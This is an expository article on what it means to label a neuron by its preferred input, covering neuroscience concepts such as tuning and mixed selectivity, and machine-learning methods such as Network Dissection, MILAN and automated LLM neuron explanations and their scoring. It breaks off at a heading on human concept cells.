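# What it means to label a neuron with the feature it responds to

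## Neurons, features and kinds of selectivity

A neuron label names a single neuron, in a brain or an artificial neural network, after the inputs that make it most active. The best-known example is the "Halle Berry neuron", a cell in a human hippocampus that fired at pictures of the actress, drawings of her and her written name, but not at other famous actors. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, discuss it alongside a "Spider-Man neuron" in CLIP, an artificial network that matches images with captions. They add that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the scientists who reported the Halle Berry cell in 2005, now doubts that line of work. Researchers within both neuroscience and machine learning disagree about how much a label tells us about a neuron, and the two fields use partly different terms to discuss the question.

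### Units and their activations

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes numbers from other units and outputs a single number, its activation. In an example from Feucht and Bau, a unit receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get about 0.67. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so this unit outputs 0.67, while a neighbour whose weighted sum is −3.02 outputs zero.

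Researchers define a neuron in different ways in convolutional networks, which mostly process images. These networks slide a filter, a small set of weights, across the whole image to produce a map with one number for each position. Some researchers treat each position on the map as a neuron. Most of the labelling work that Feucht and Bau review treats the entire filter (also known as a channel) as the neuron, and summarizes the map, for example by taking its maximum, to get one number per image. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and feeds its own activations back into itself. Each unit therefore has a new activation at every time step, which depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one, and a label may hold at one point in a task and fail at another.

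Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP expands the list of numbers at a position into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and then shrinks the list with a matrix called the down-projection. The neurons are the entries of the longer list, just before the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish these activations from the MLP's output, in which every number blends many neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, also use activations after the nonlinear function, recording one value per token (a word or piece of a word).

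In a brain recording, the counterpart of an activation is a firing rate, the number of electrical spikes a cell produces per second. Firing varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, so experimenters choose a time window and average over repetitions. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied two monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. They measured each cell's activity in each time window and averaged it over the trials of each type, usually 5 to 20 per session. The 1,008 cells gave 2,047 such responses related to the task. Each label therefore applied to a cell during a particular part of the trial rather than to the cell in general.

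A unit's preferred input is the input that activates it most, either among those that someone has tested or among all possible inputs of a given size. A tuning curve gives more information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) define it as a mapping from the magnitude of some feature to the magnitude of the response. In the juice experiment, one cell's firing increased almost linearly with the amount of juice A on offer and did not depend on the amount of juice B. Its preferred input is a large offer of juice A. An imaginary cell that stays silent until the offer of juice A reaches its maximum would have the same preferred input, but its response would not distinguish a small offer from a medium one.

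The word "feature" is ambiguous. He and colleagues use it for something inside the network, such as an ear detector, while other authors use it for the ear itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes the same ambiguity in machine learning between the vehicle of a representation and its content. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the content, which is a property of the input or a variable of the task, and "label" for the name of a feature that someone assigns to a unit. A unit's selectivity for a feature is how much its activation differs between inputs that have the feature and inputs that lack it.

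### Three things a label can mean

Calling a unit a "face neuron" can mean that faces activate it, that its activity indicates a face is present, or that the network uses it to process faces. People easily shift between these meanings, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Faces drive a unit if its activation goes up when a face appears, whereas the unit signals faces if its activation indicates that a face is present. Suppose that a unit fires on 90% of images with a face and 10% of images without one, and that 5% of all images contain a face. Faces drive this unit strongly, but out of every 1,000 images it fires on 45 with a face and 95 without, so only about a third of the images it fires on contain a face. A unit can also signal a feature that does not drive it, for instance by falling silent whenever the feature is present.

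Signalling in this sense requires little. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how several fields use the word "representation", and the least demanding sense they describe requires only that an internal state depend statistically on something in the world. By that standard, a heart rate represents excitement. They also point out that such a dependence often doesn't determine a single label. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information at once about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and visual texture. To choose among those three labels, a researcher needs further information, such as the animal's task or what other cells do with the signal.

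Whether a network uses a unit is a causal question, and the standard test is ablation, in which researchers remove the unit's contribution and see how the output changes. They can set the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Arora and colleagues mainly use the average, and note that zeros, though simpler, may push a network into states it does not normally enter. The equivalent in animals is a lesion or a temporary inactivation, for example with light-sensitive proteins. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which zeroing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the unit, but weaker evidence that it uses the unit to detect snow, because ablation removes everything the unit contributes, including anything the label leaves out.

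Some philosophers hold that an internal state must both carry information about a feature and be used by the system to count as representing it. On the account in *Representation in large language models*, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, and exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 researchers descriptions of brain activity and asked how far they agreed with six statements about it, including that the activity "responds to", "carries information" about or "represents" a stimulus. The respondents were uncertain about when to speak of representation, and they preferred causal wording. "Responds to faces" is the safer phrase, and a list of strongly activating inputs can support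 no stronger claim.

### Pure and mixed selectivity

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, and neuroscientists sort them by how the influences combine. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, speak of mixed selectivity when several statistically independent variables modulate a cell's activity in a consistent way. The mixing is linear if a weighted sum of the variables reproduces the activity, and nonlinear otherwise. For two variables *a* and *b*, the response *r* of a unit (measured from its resting level) is

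r = w1·a + w2·b + w3·a·b

In a unit with pure selectivity, only *w1* or only *w2* is nonzero. In linear mixed selectivity, both are nonzero but *w3* is zero, so the effect of *a* doesn't depend on *b*. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, *w3* is nonzero, so the effect of each variable depends on the other.

Let *a* be 1 when an animal sees a certain cue and *b* be 1 when it is in a certain context. Three hypothetical units behave as follows.

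| Cue (a) | Context (b) | Pure: r = 10a | Linear mixed: r = 5a + 5b | Nonlinear mixed: r = 10ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three units reach their maximum when cue and context occur together, so they can't be told apart from that row alone. The weight *w3* is the sum of the responses in the first and last rows minus the sum of the responses in the middle two. It is 0 for the pure and linear units and 10 for the nonlinear one.

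A unit can mix its inputs nonlinearly just by adding them and applying a threshold, as in the circuits that Tye and colleagues draw. Suppose cue and context each contribute 10, and the unit subtracts 10 from the sum before applying a ReLU. Its output is 0 when only one input is present and 10 when both are, as in the last column of the table.

In real recordings, researchers sort cells into these classes with statistical tests. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* describes a typical procedure. The researchers regressed each cell's average firing rate on the content and state of a gaze. They classed a cell as pure if only one variable had a significant effect (p < 0.05), and as a candidate for mixed selectivity if both did. They then added the interaction term and classed a cell as nonlinear if the interaction was significant. They classed the remaining candidates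 as linear. A cell can therefore be classed as pure or linear because its second effect or its interaction is absent, or because there were too few trials to detect it.

A cell's class also depends on which variables the experimenter lists. Onken and colleagues list ten variables that cells in the juice experiment might encode, including "value difference", which is the value of the chosen juice minus the value of the other. A cell that tracks this difference counts as pure if the list includes the difference, but as linearly mixed if the list includes only the two separate values.

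### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Machine-learning researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several features that look unrelated to people, and monosemantic if it responds to a single feature. Feucht and Bau mention units in the early layers of language models that activate for several different, rare word sequences. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the word "polysemantic" to a 2016 paper and treats "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientists' name for the same thing.

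The two ideas overlap, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Whether a cell shows mixed selectivity depends on which variables the experimenter chose to vary. A cell that responds to a cue only in one context has mixed selectivity, but the cue and context are related, and "this cue in this context" is a good single label. A cell can also appear purely selective in a juice experiment and still respond to many things that the monkey never encountered in the laboratory.

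Calling a neuron polysemantic requires a human judgement that the features it responds to are unrelated. This judgement can be wrong, because two groups of inputs may share a property that nobody has noticed. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) offers a firmer criterion, by which a neuron is clearly polysemantic if it combines features that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can check whether features meet this criterion in artificial data that they built themselves, but they have to rely on judgement for photographs or web text.

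In a designed neuroscience task, every variable has some value on every trial, so the experimenter can fill all four rows of the table above. The features that interest machine-learning researchers are absent from most inputs, and two unrelated ones may hardly ever occur together. The last row is then nearly empty, leaving little evidence on whether the unit mixes them linearly. Neuroscientists, as He and colleagues observe, have looked for the benefits of mixing, whereas researchers who want to interpret artificial networks have mostly seen it as an obstacle.

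### Neurons as directions

A layer of *n* neurons turns each input into *n* activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight, and the input's value along that direction is the weighted sum of its activations. A single neuron is the direction in which that neuron's weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Because the layer has infinitely many directions and only *n* neurons, the claim that neurons are the right places to look for features needs an argument.

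Shi and colleagues illustrate the point with two neurons and two features. If the first neuron carries *a* and the second carries *b*, both are pure. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the activations become

r1 = (a − b)/√2 and r2 = (a + b)/√2

Each neuron now responds to both features, but no information is lost, because (r1 + r2)/√2 gives back *a* exactly and (r2 − r1)/√2 gives back *b*. The features are still at right angles to each other, but they no longer line up with the neurons. Mixed responses of this kind come from the choice of coordinates and can arise without superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

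In some layers, however, the neurons' own axes are not arbitrary. In the rotated example, the first neuron's value is negative when *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. A ReLU would replace it with zero, and the combination that should give *a* = 0 would then give 0.5. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately can therefore distort features under some rotations, which favours lining features up with neurons. Arora and colleagues describe MLP activations as a "privileged basis" for this reason, whereas the MLP's output has no such function acting on each number. The axes may also matter in brains, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, connections between neurons are typically sparse, so a downstream cell may be unable to read a rotated code as easily as the original.

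### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how informative a single neuron's label is. Some think single neurons stand for features, so a good label is a finding about how the network works. Others think neurons mix several variables and that the mixing is useful, so a label that names one feature omits part of the neuron's function. Still others think features are directions shared among neurons, so a neuron's label describes one axis that may overlap with many features. These views differ on four questions: whether a label holds outside the neuron's strongest responses; whether neurons fall into distinct classes, and whether the answer depends on which neurons the researchers excluded beforehand; whether the network performs worse without the labelled neurons; and whether a label captures all the information a neuron carries.

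## How a unit is labelled from the inputs that drive it most

To label a unit, researchers usually run many inputs through a network, pick out the ones that activate the unit most, and look for a name that fits those inputs. Some methods choose the name from a fixed list of concepts, and others have a person or a language model write it. Methods also differ in how they score the match between name and unit, so the same unit can look like a clear detector on one score and unselective on another.

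### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of this work with a method for image networks. The method uses Broden, a dataset of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with the concepts they show. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in more detail and reports that Broden has 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

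A unit here is a whole convolutional filter, with its map of activations. The labelling has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the positions above the threshold. The marked positions form the unit's mask.
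4. Compare the mask with the pixels that show each concept, adding up over all images that have labels of that kind.
5. Give the unit the concept with the best match, and call the unit a detector if the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = positions in both the mask and the concept / positions in either

Suppose the dataset has 1,000,000 positions. The unit's mask covers 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and the two overlap on 1,500. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500, so the IoU is 1,500/23,500, or about 0.064. Unless another concept scores higher, the unit is labelled a lamp detector, even though 70% of its strong activations fall outside lamps and its mask covers only 7.5% of the lamp positions. Still, the overlap is about 15 times what chance would produce, since a mask of this size placed at random would overlap lamps on about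 100 positions.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network they found most interpretable, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any concept, and as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

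The scores are low partly because the mask always covers about 0.5% of positions, so it can overlap only a small part of a concept that covers much more. If every strong activation of the unit above fell on a lamp, its IoU would be 5,000/20,000 = 0.25. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of positions can't reach 0.04. An IoU of 0.3 may therefore be close to the maximum for one concept and well below it for another, which makes any single threshold hard to interpret.

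Bau and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence of their main use of the method, which was to compare networks with one another, or a layer with a rotated copy of itself. It doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its label.

People also checked the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognize scenes. For each unit, raters saw the 15 images that drew its strongest responses, with the active regions highlighted, and voted on whether the label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. The raters saw only the strongest responses, so their votes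 don't show whether a label fits the rest of the unit's activity.

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to. With any fixed list, a unit that responds to something missing from the list will get either no label or the nearest one available. Zhou and colleagues show a unit that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk" and people labelled "horizontal lines", and another that the algorithm matched with a chequered texture and people matched with windows.

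### Class selectivity and precision

Many image datasets have no pixel labels, only one class for each image. For these, researchers often use a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ1 − μ2) / (μ1 + μ2)

Here μ1 is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most on average, and μ2 is its mean over all other images. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Another common measure is precision, the share of a unit's strongest activations that belong to one class. Researchers might take the 60 images that activate a unit most and call the unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of those images show the same kind of object.

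Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several such measures to the same units of AlexNet, this time trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measures gave very different results. Of 2,239 units in one late layer, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

Even units that did well on both measures were poor detectors. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 had a selectivity index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, meaning that 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. But the network correctly classified 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and the top 60 images included only 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

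A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also many more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. This unit's highest informedness was 0.82 out of a possible 1, but about 99 of every 100 images above that threshold showed something other than a Monarch. Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a modest fraction of the others outnumbered them.

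The selectivity index doesn't show this because it compares only averages. The unit's mean activation was 39.2 for Monarchs, so an index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for all other images. That mean was low because most of the other images didn't activate the unit at all, although more than 100,000 did to some degree.

Gale and colleagues also took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. The precision of these units for buses was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The two measures are not entirely comparable, because Network Dissection tests where in a picture the activation falls and uses a different set of pictures. But the results show that a unit Network Dissection labels a "bus detector" may be of little use for picking out photographs of buses.

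Researchers can also generate an image that activates a unit as much as possible, rather than search a dataset for one. This method is called activation maximization. Freiesleben points out that the result varies greatly with the starting image and the settings, and that people may read familiar objects into it. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 generated images per unit. For fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers they tested, at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object in the images. For one of these units, every volunteer saw an object, and the agreed name was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

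Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they accept that this depends partly on how strictly one uses the term. They think unit 1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If they are right, "Monarch butterfly" is the wrong name for that feature, though it is still a useful clue to what the feature is.

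### Labels in free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes its own descriptions of units and so does not need a list of concepts. It represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. For example, one unit in a scene classifier responded to patches of grass near animals but not to grass on its own, which no single concept in Broden covers.

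To train MILAN, the researchers showed such image sets to people and asked what the marked regions had in common. They collected 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks. From these they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to give description *d* for image set *E*, written p(*d* | *E*), and another to estimate how likely a person is to use *d* for any unit, written p(*d*). MILAN then looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

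log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term penalizes descriptions that would fit many units. Suppose people would describe a unit's images as "text" with probability 0.10 and as "text on screens" with probability 0.05. An ordinary captioning model would output "text". But if people use "text" for 5% of all units and "text on screens" for only 0.1%, the scores are log(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.7 and log(0.05/0.001) ≈ 3.9 (natural logarithms), so MILAN selects the more specific description.

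At full strength, the penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the second term by 0.2. In the invented example, the scores become −1.70 for "text" and −1.61 for "text on screens", so the specific label still scores higher, but only by 0.09.

MILAN was tested on networks whose units it had not seen in training, and its descriptions were scored by how close they came in meaning to those that people wrote. On this measure, called BERTScore, MILAN reached 0.31 to 0.38 across four networks, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for ordinary captioning and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. MILAN still made mistakes, such as missing the cupcakes in a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. The people who wrote the reference descriptions had also seen only the same 15 images per unit as MILAN, so their agreement with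 it can't show that a description fits the unit's other responses.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The most influential method for language models comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 receives five 64-token text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the activations perfectly, up to a change of scale, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

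For example, suppose a neuron outputs 10 at the word "Tuesday" and 0 at the nine other tokens of a text, one of which is "Friday". Under the explanation "days of the week", the predicted output is 10 at both "Tuesday" and "Friday", and the correlation between predicted and actual outputs is 0.67. If the text did not contain "Friday", the same explanation would score 1, so the score depends on whether the test text includes cases where the explanation is wrong.

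Most of the explanations scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested the explanations against all the text they should apply to and reported high error rates even for the most confident ones.

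OpenAI also pointed out that a neuron may do something too complex for a short explanation, or respond to a concept that people have no word for. And the method describes only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, but it would get the same label either way.

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce developed the method further in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) and labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so each needs two labels. One neuron activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

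The main change was to write 25 candidate descriptions for each label and keep the one that scored highest. A version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had trained for the task wrote the candidates after reading 10 to 20 top excerpts. A smaller model then simulated the neuron from each candidate to produce the score. For a neuron that responded to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a description that listed the fragments scored 0.86, one that mentioned capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one about technical information and official documents scored 0.01. The process cost about 5 cents per neuron.

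On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. But Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar automatic system, which may have favoured the automatic ones. With a larger Llama model that they had not trained for the task as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The expert also tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the automatic system. The results support the claim that automatic labels are about as good as an expert's, but are weaker evidence of how good either is.

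Recent methods mostly add steps to the same procedure. *NeuronScope* (2026) has several AI agents work together to explain polysemantic neurons, and scores the result by correlation on held-out text. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work among GPT-5 agents that propose, test and review explanations for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *ADAG* (2026) departs further from the original procedure by grouping neurons into clusters and describing both the input tokens that activate each cluster and the output tokens that the cluster promotes or suppresses. This addresses OpenAI's example of the full stop, since two neurons with the same inputs can get different labels.

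### Testing the scores

Because there are so many ways to score a label, researchers have begun to test the scoring methods. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, start with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit activates on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels score as follows.

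| Label | Share of the unit's activations that fit the label | Share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the images that activate the unit can't tell "pet" from "animal", because both fit all of them. Someone who looks only at whether pictures of dogs, cats, pets or animals activate the unit can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU gives the right label the highest score because it counts both kinds of mistake. (The terms vary between authors: Gale and colleagues call the share of activations that fit a label "precision", but Oikarinen and colleagues call it "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active.)

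Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests, both of which alter the correct concept for a unit. One test removes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The other adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should score the altered concept lower than the correct one. They required this for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and among idealized units that match a concept exactly.

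Of 18 measures, only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Looking only at the most activating inputs never showed that a concept was too broad. The difference between mean activations, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index, often did not show that a concept was too narrow.

Correlation passes only if the test inputs are a fair sample. Bills and colleagues, like many after them, instead combined the texts that activate a neuron most with some random ones. With 25 inputs of each kind, doubling the breadth of the concept lowered the correlation for only 60% of real units, because most concepts are rare. If a concept occurs in 0.2% of inputs, doubling its breadth adds another 0.2%. About 95% of the time, a random sample of 25 inputs will contain none of these added inputs, so the broader label will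 make no visible mistakes.

This matters for the scores above. Bills and colleagues write on their contributions page that one of them noticed early on that the explanations were too broad, an error that their way of sampling tends to hide. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and only 5 random ones for each neuron, and say that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behaviour.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function is known, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation over a fair sample scored highest, at 0.88. IoU scored 0.81, and correlation over top and random inputs scored only 0.66.

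A fair test with human raters is expensive because someone has to check every image against the label. Raters also make mistakes, which matter most for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard and a rater is wrong 13% of the time, the rater finds about 9 of the lizards but also reports about 129 that aren't there. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They showed raters mainly the images that matter most for the correlation, and combined several ratings with a prior estimate from an image model. This cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

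The best labels in that study came from Linear Explanations, a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It did better than newer methods based on large language models, including Describe-and-Dissect. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, reports that its labels had the highest quality on average. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that earlier human studies, including those for Describe-and-Dissect, asked raters only about the most activating images. A fluent description of those images can do well on such a test but worse on one that covers all images. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to improve labels for vision units over several rounds, applies a stricter test by measuring correlation over a standard validation set.

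### Where scores now stand

The available figures for language models are hard to compare, because the score depends heavily on who or what does the scoring.

| Neurons | Labels written by | Activations predicted by | Mean correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.16 | Chen |
| 400 in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Jev | 0.20 | Chen |
| 100 in Llama-3.1-8B | Trained GPT-4o-mini | Trained 8B Llama model | 0.61 | Choi and colleagues |
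| 100 in Llama-3.1-8B | Trained GPT-4o-mini | Untrained 70B Llama model | 0.38 | Choi and colleagues |
| 100 in Llama-3.1-8B | Human expert | Trained 8B Llama model | 0.55 | Choi and colleagues |
| 100 in Llama-3.1-8B | Human expert | Untrained 70B Llama model | 0.34 | Choi and colleagues |

"Trained" means trained specifically for the task. The figures for GPT-2 XL come from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), which tests how well one can score without using the explanation. In the data OpenAI released, each neuron's five most activating texts come first. A rule that predicts high activation throughout those five texts, and none elsewhere, reaches a correlation of 0.23, better than GPT-4 did with the explanations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut, but the result shows that it is possible to score 0.16, or even 0.23, without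 knowing which words activate the neuron.

But the explanations carry some information. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.20 with the right explanations but only 0.02 when Chen shuffled them among neurons. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from distinguishing the strongly activating texts from the others, and little came from finding the right words within a text.

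Chen found a similar problem in fuzzing, a test that needs less compute, in which a language model sees a text with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. In stored tests of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, the wrong examples had more marks on average than the right ones (3.6 against 1.9). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, was correct 97% of the time (averaged over right and wrong examples), while the language models were correct 84% of the time. Chen recommends that researchers report, next to every score, the best score possible without the explanation. The study does not show that published rankings of labelling methods are wrong.

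Scores for individual units are even less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same sparse autoencoder features in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording an explanation hardly affected its simulation score, but drawing a new random set of activating examples changed the scores so much that almost none of the variation reflected stable differences between features. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

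Average scores were much steadier, so van der Ben and colleagues warn that averages can hide this instability. They did not test ordinary neurons, but researchers score neuron labels with the same kind of procedure. If the result carries over, a single high score is weak evidence for any one neuron's label, and a researcher who selects a neuron for its high score should check the label again on new examples.

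## The case that single neurons stand for features

Naming a neuron after its preferred input makes most sense if the neuron stands for one thing. The classic case that sensory neurons do this is the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Later researchers have supported the view with recordings from human patients, particular units in artificial networks and, most recently, written descriptions of hundreds of monkey neurons.

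### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Barlow stated the doctrine as five "dogmas", which he acknowledged were speculative:

1. To understand how a nervous system works, one has to study the interactions between cells, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. The features that trigger sensory neurons match redundant patterns in the input, as a result of experience as well as development.
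4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those that a word stands for.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its feature is present.

The argument for meaningful neurons comes mainly from the second and third claims. Sensory input is redundant, because much of it can be predicted from the rest. If several points in a row lie on the boundary between a dark and a bright area, the next point probably does too. Barlow (1961) had already suggested that the relay stations of the senses might recode this input into a less redundant form. One cell that signals an edge can replace many cells that each signal the brightness of a point. If later stages do the same with recurring combinations of edges, fewer cells need to be active at any moment, and each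 one carries more information about the world. On this account, neurons come to stand for meaningful features because the world contains recurring patterns, which can be represented with fewer active cells if they have their own cells.

A sparse code, in which few cells are active at a time, can still distinguish a huge number of stimuli. If exactly 10 of 1,000 neurons are active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible combinations. If each stimulus had its own neuron, the same 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 stimuli. Barlow's neurons are therefore more like words than sentences, since each has its own meaning but describing a scene takes several.

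The fifth claim, that a neuron's firing rate measures certainty that its feature is present, gives a reason to label neurons from their strongest responses. If the claim is true, the inputs that drive a neuron most are the clearest examples of its feature, and weaker responses should come from doubtful cases of the same feature rather than from something unrelated. Checking this requires looking at the weaker responses too.

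### Grandmother cells

People often confuse Barlow's doctrine with the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

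Before the joke, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had made a similar proposal seriously. In 1967 he proposed "gnostic" neurons, each of which would respond to one familiar perception, such as a particular face. Both versions require each cell to respond to only one object, but they allow several cells to respond to the same object. As Gross defines the term, many grandmother cells may respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two need not destroy the representation of her. Textbooks often use a stricter version, with exactly one cell per object, because it is easy to refute.

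Barlow rejected grandmother cells. He thought one cell could not represent every aspect of something a person perceives, and that a small group of cells would have to do it together. William James had written in 1890 of a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness might be attached. Barlow called his cells "cardinal" cells because the church has many cardinals but only one pope.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. In the early 1970s, Gross and colleagues reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to faces or hands. Many people took these cells as support for grandmother cells, but Gross notes that even the most selective face cells usually respond to several faces, more weakly to some than others, so they are not grandmother cells for a particular face. This is less of a problem for Barlow, who needed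 only that each cell have its own meaning and that few cells be active at once.

### Concept cells in the human brain

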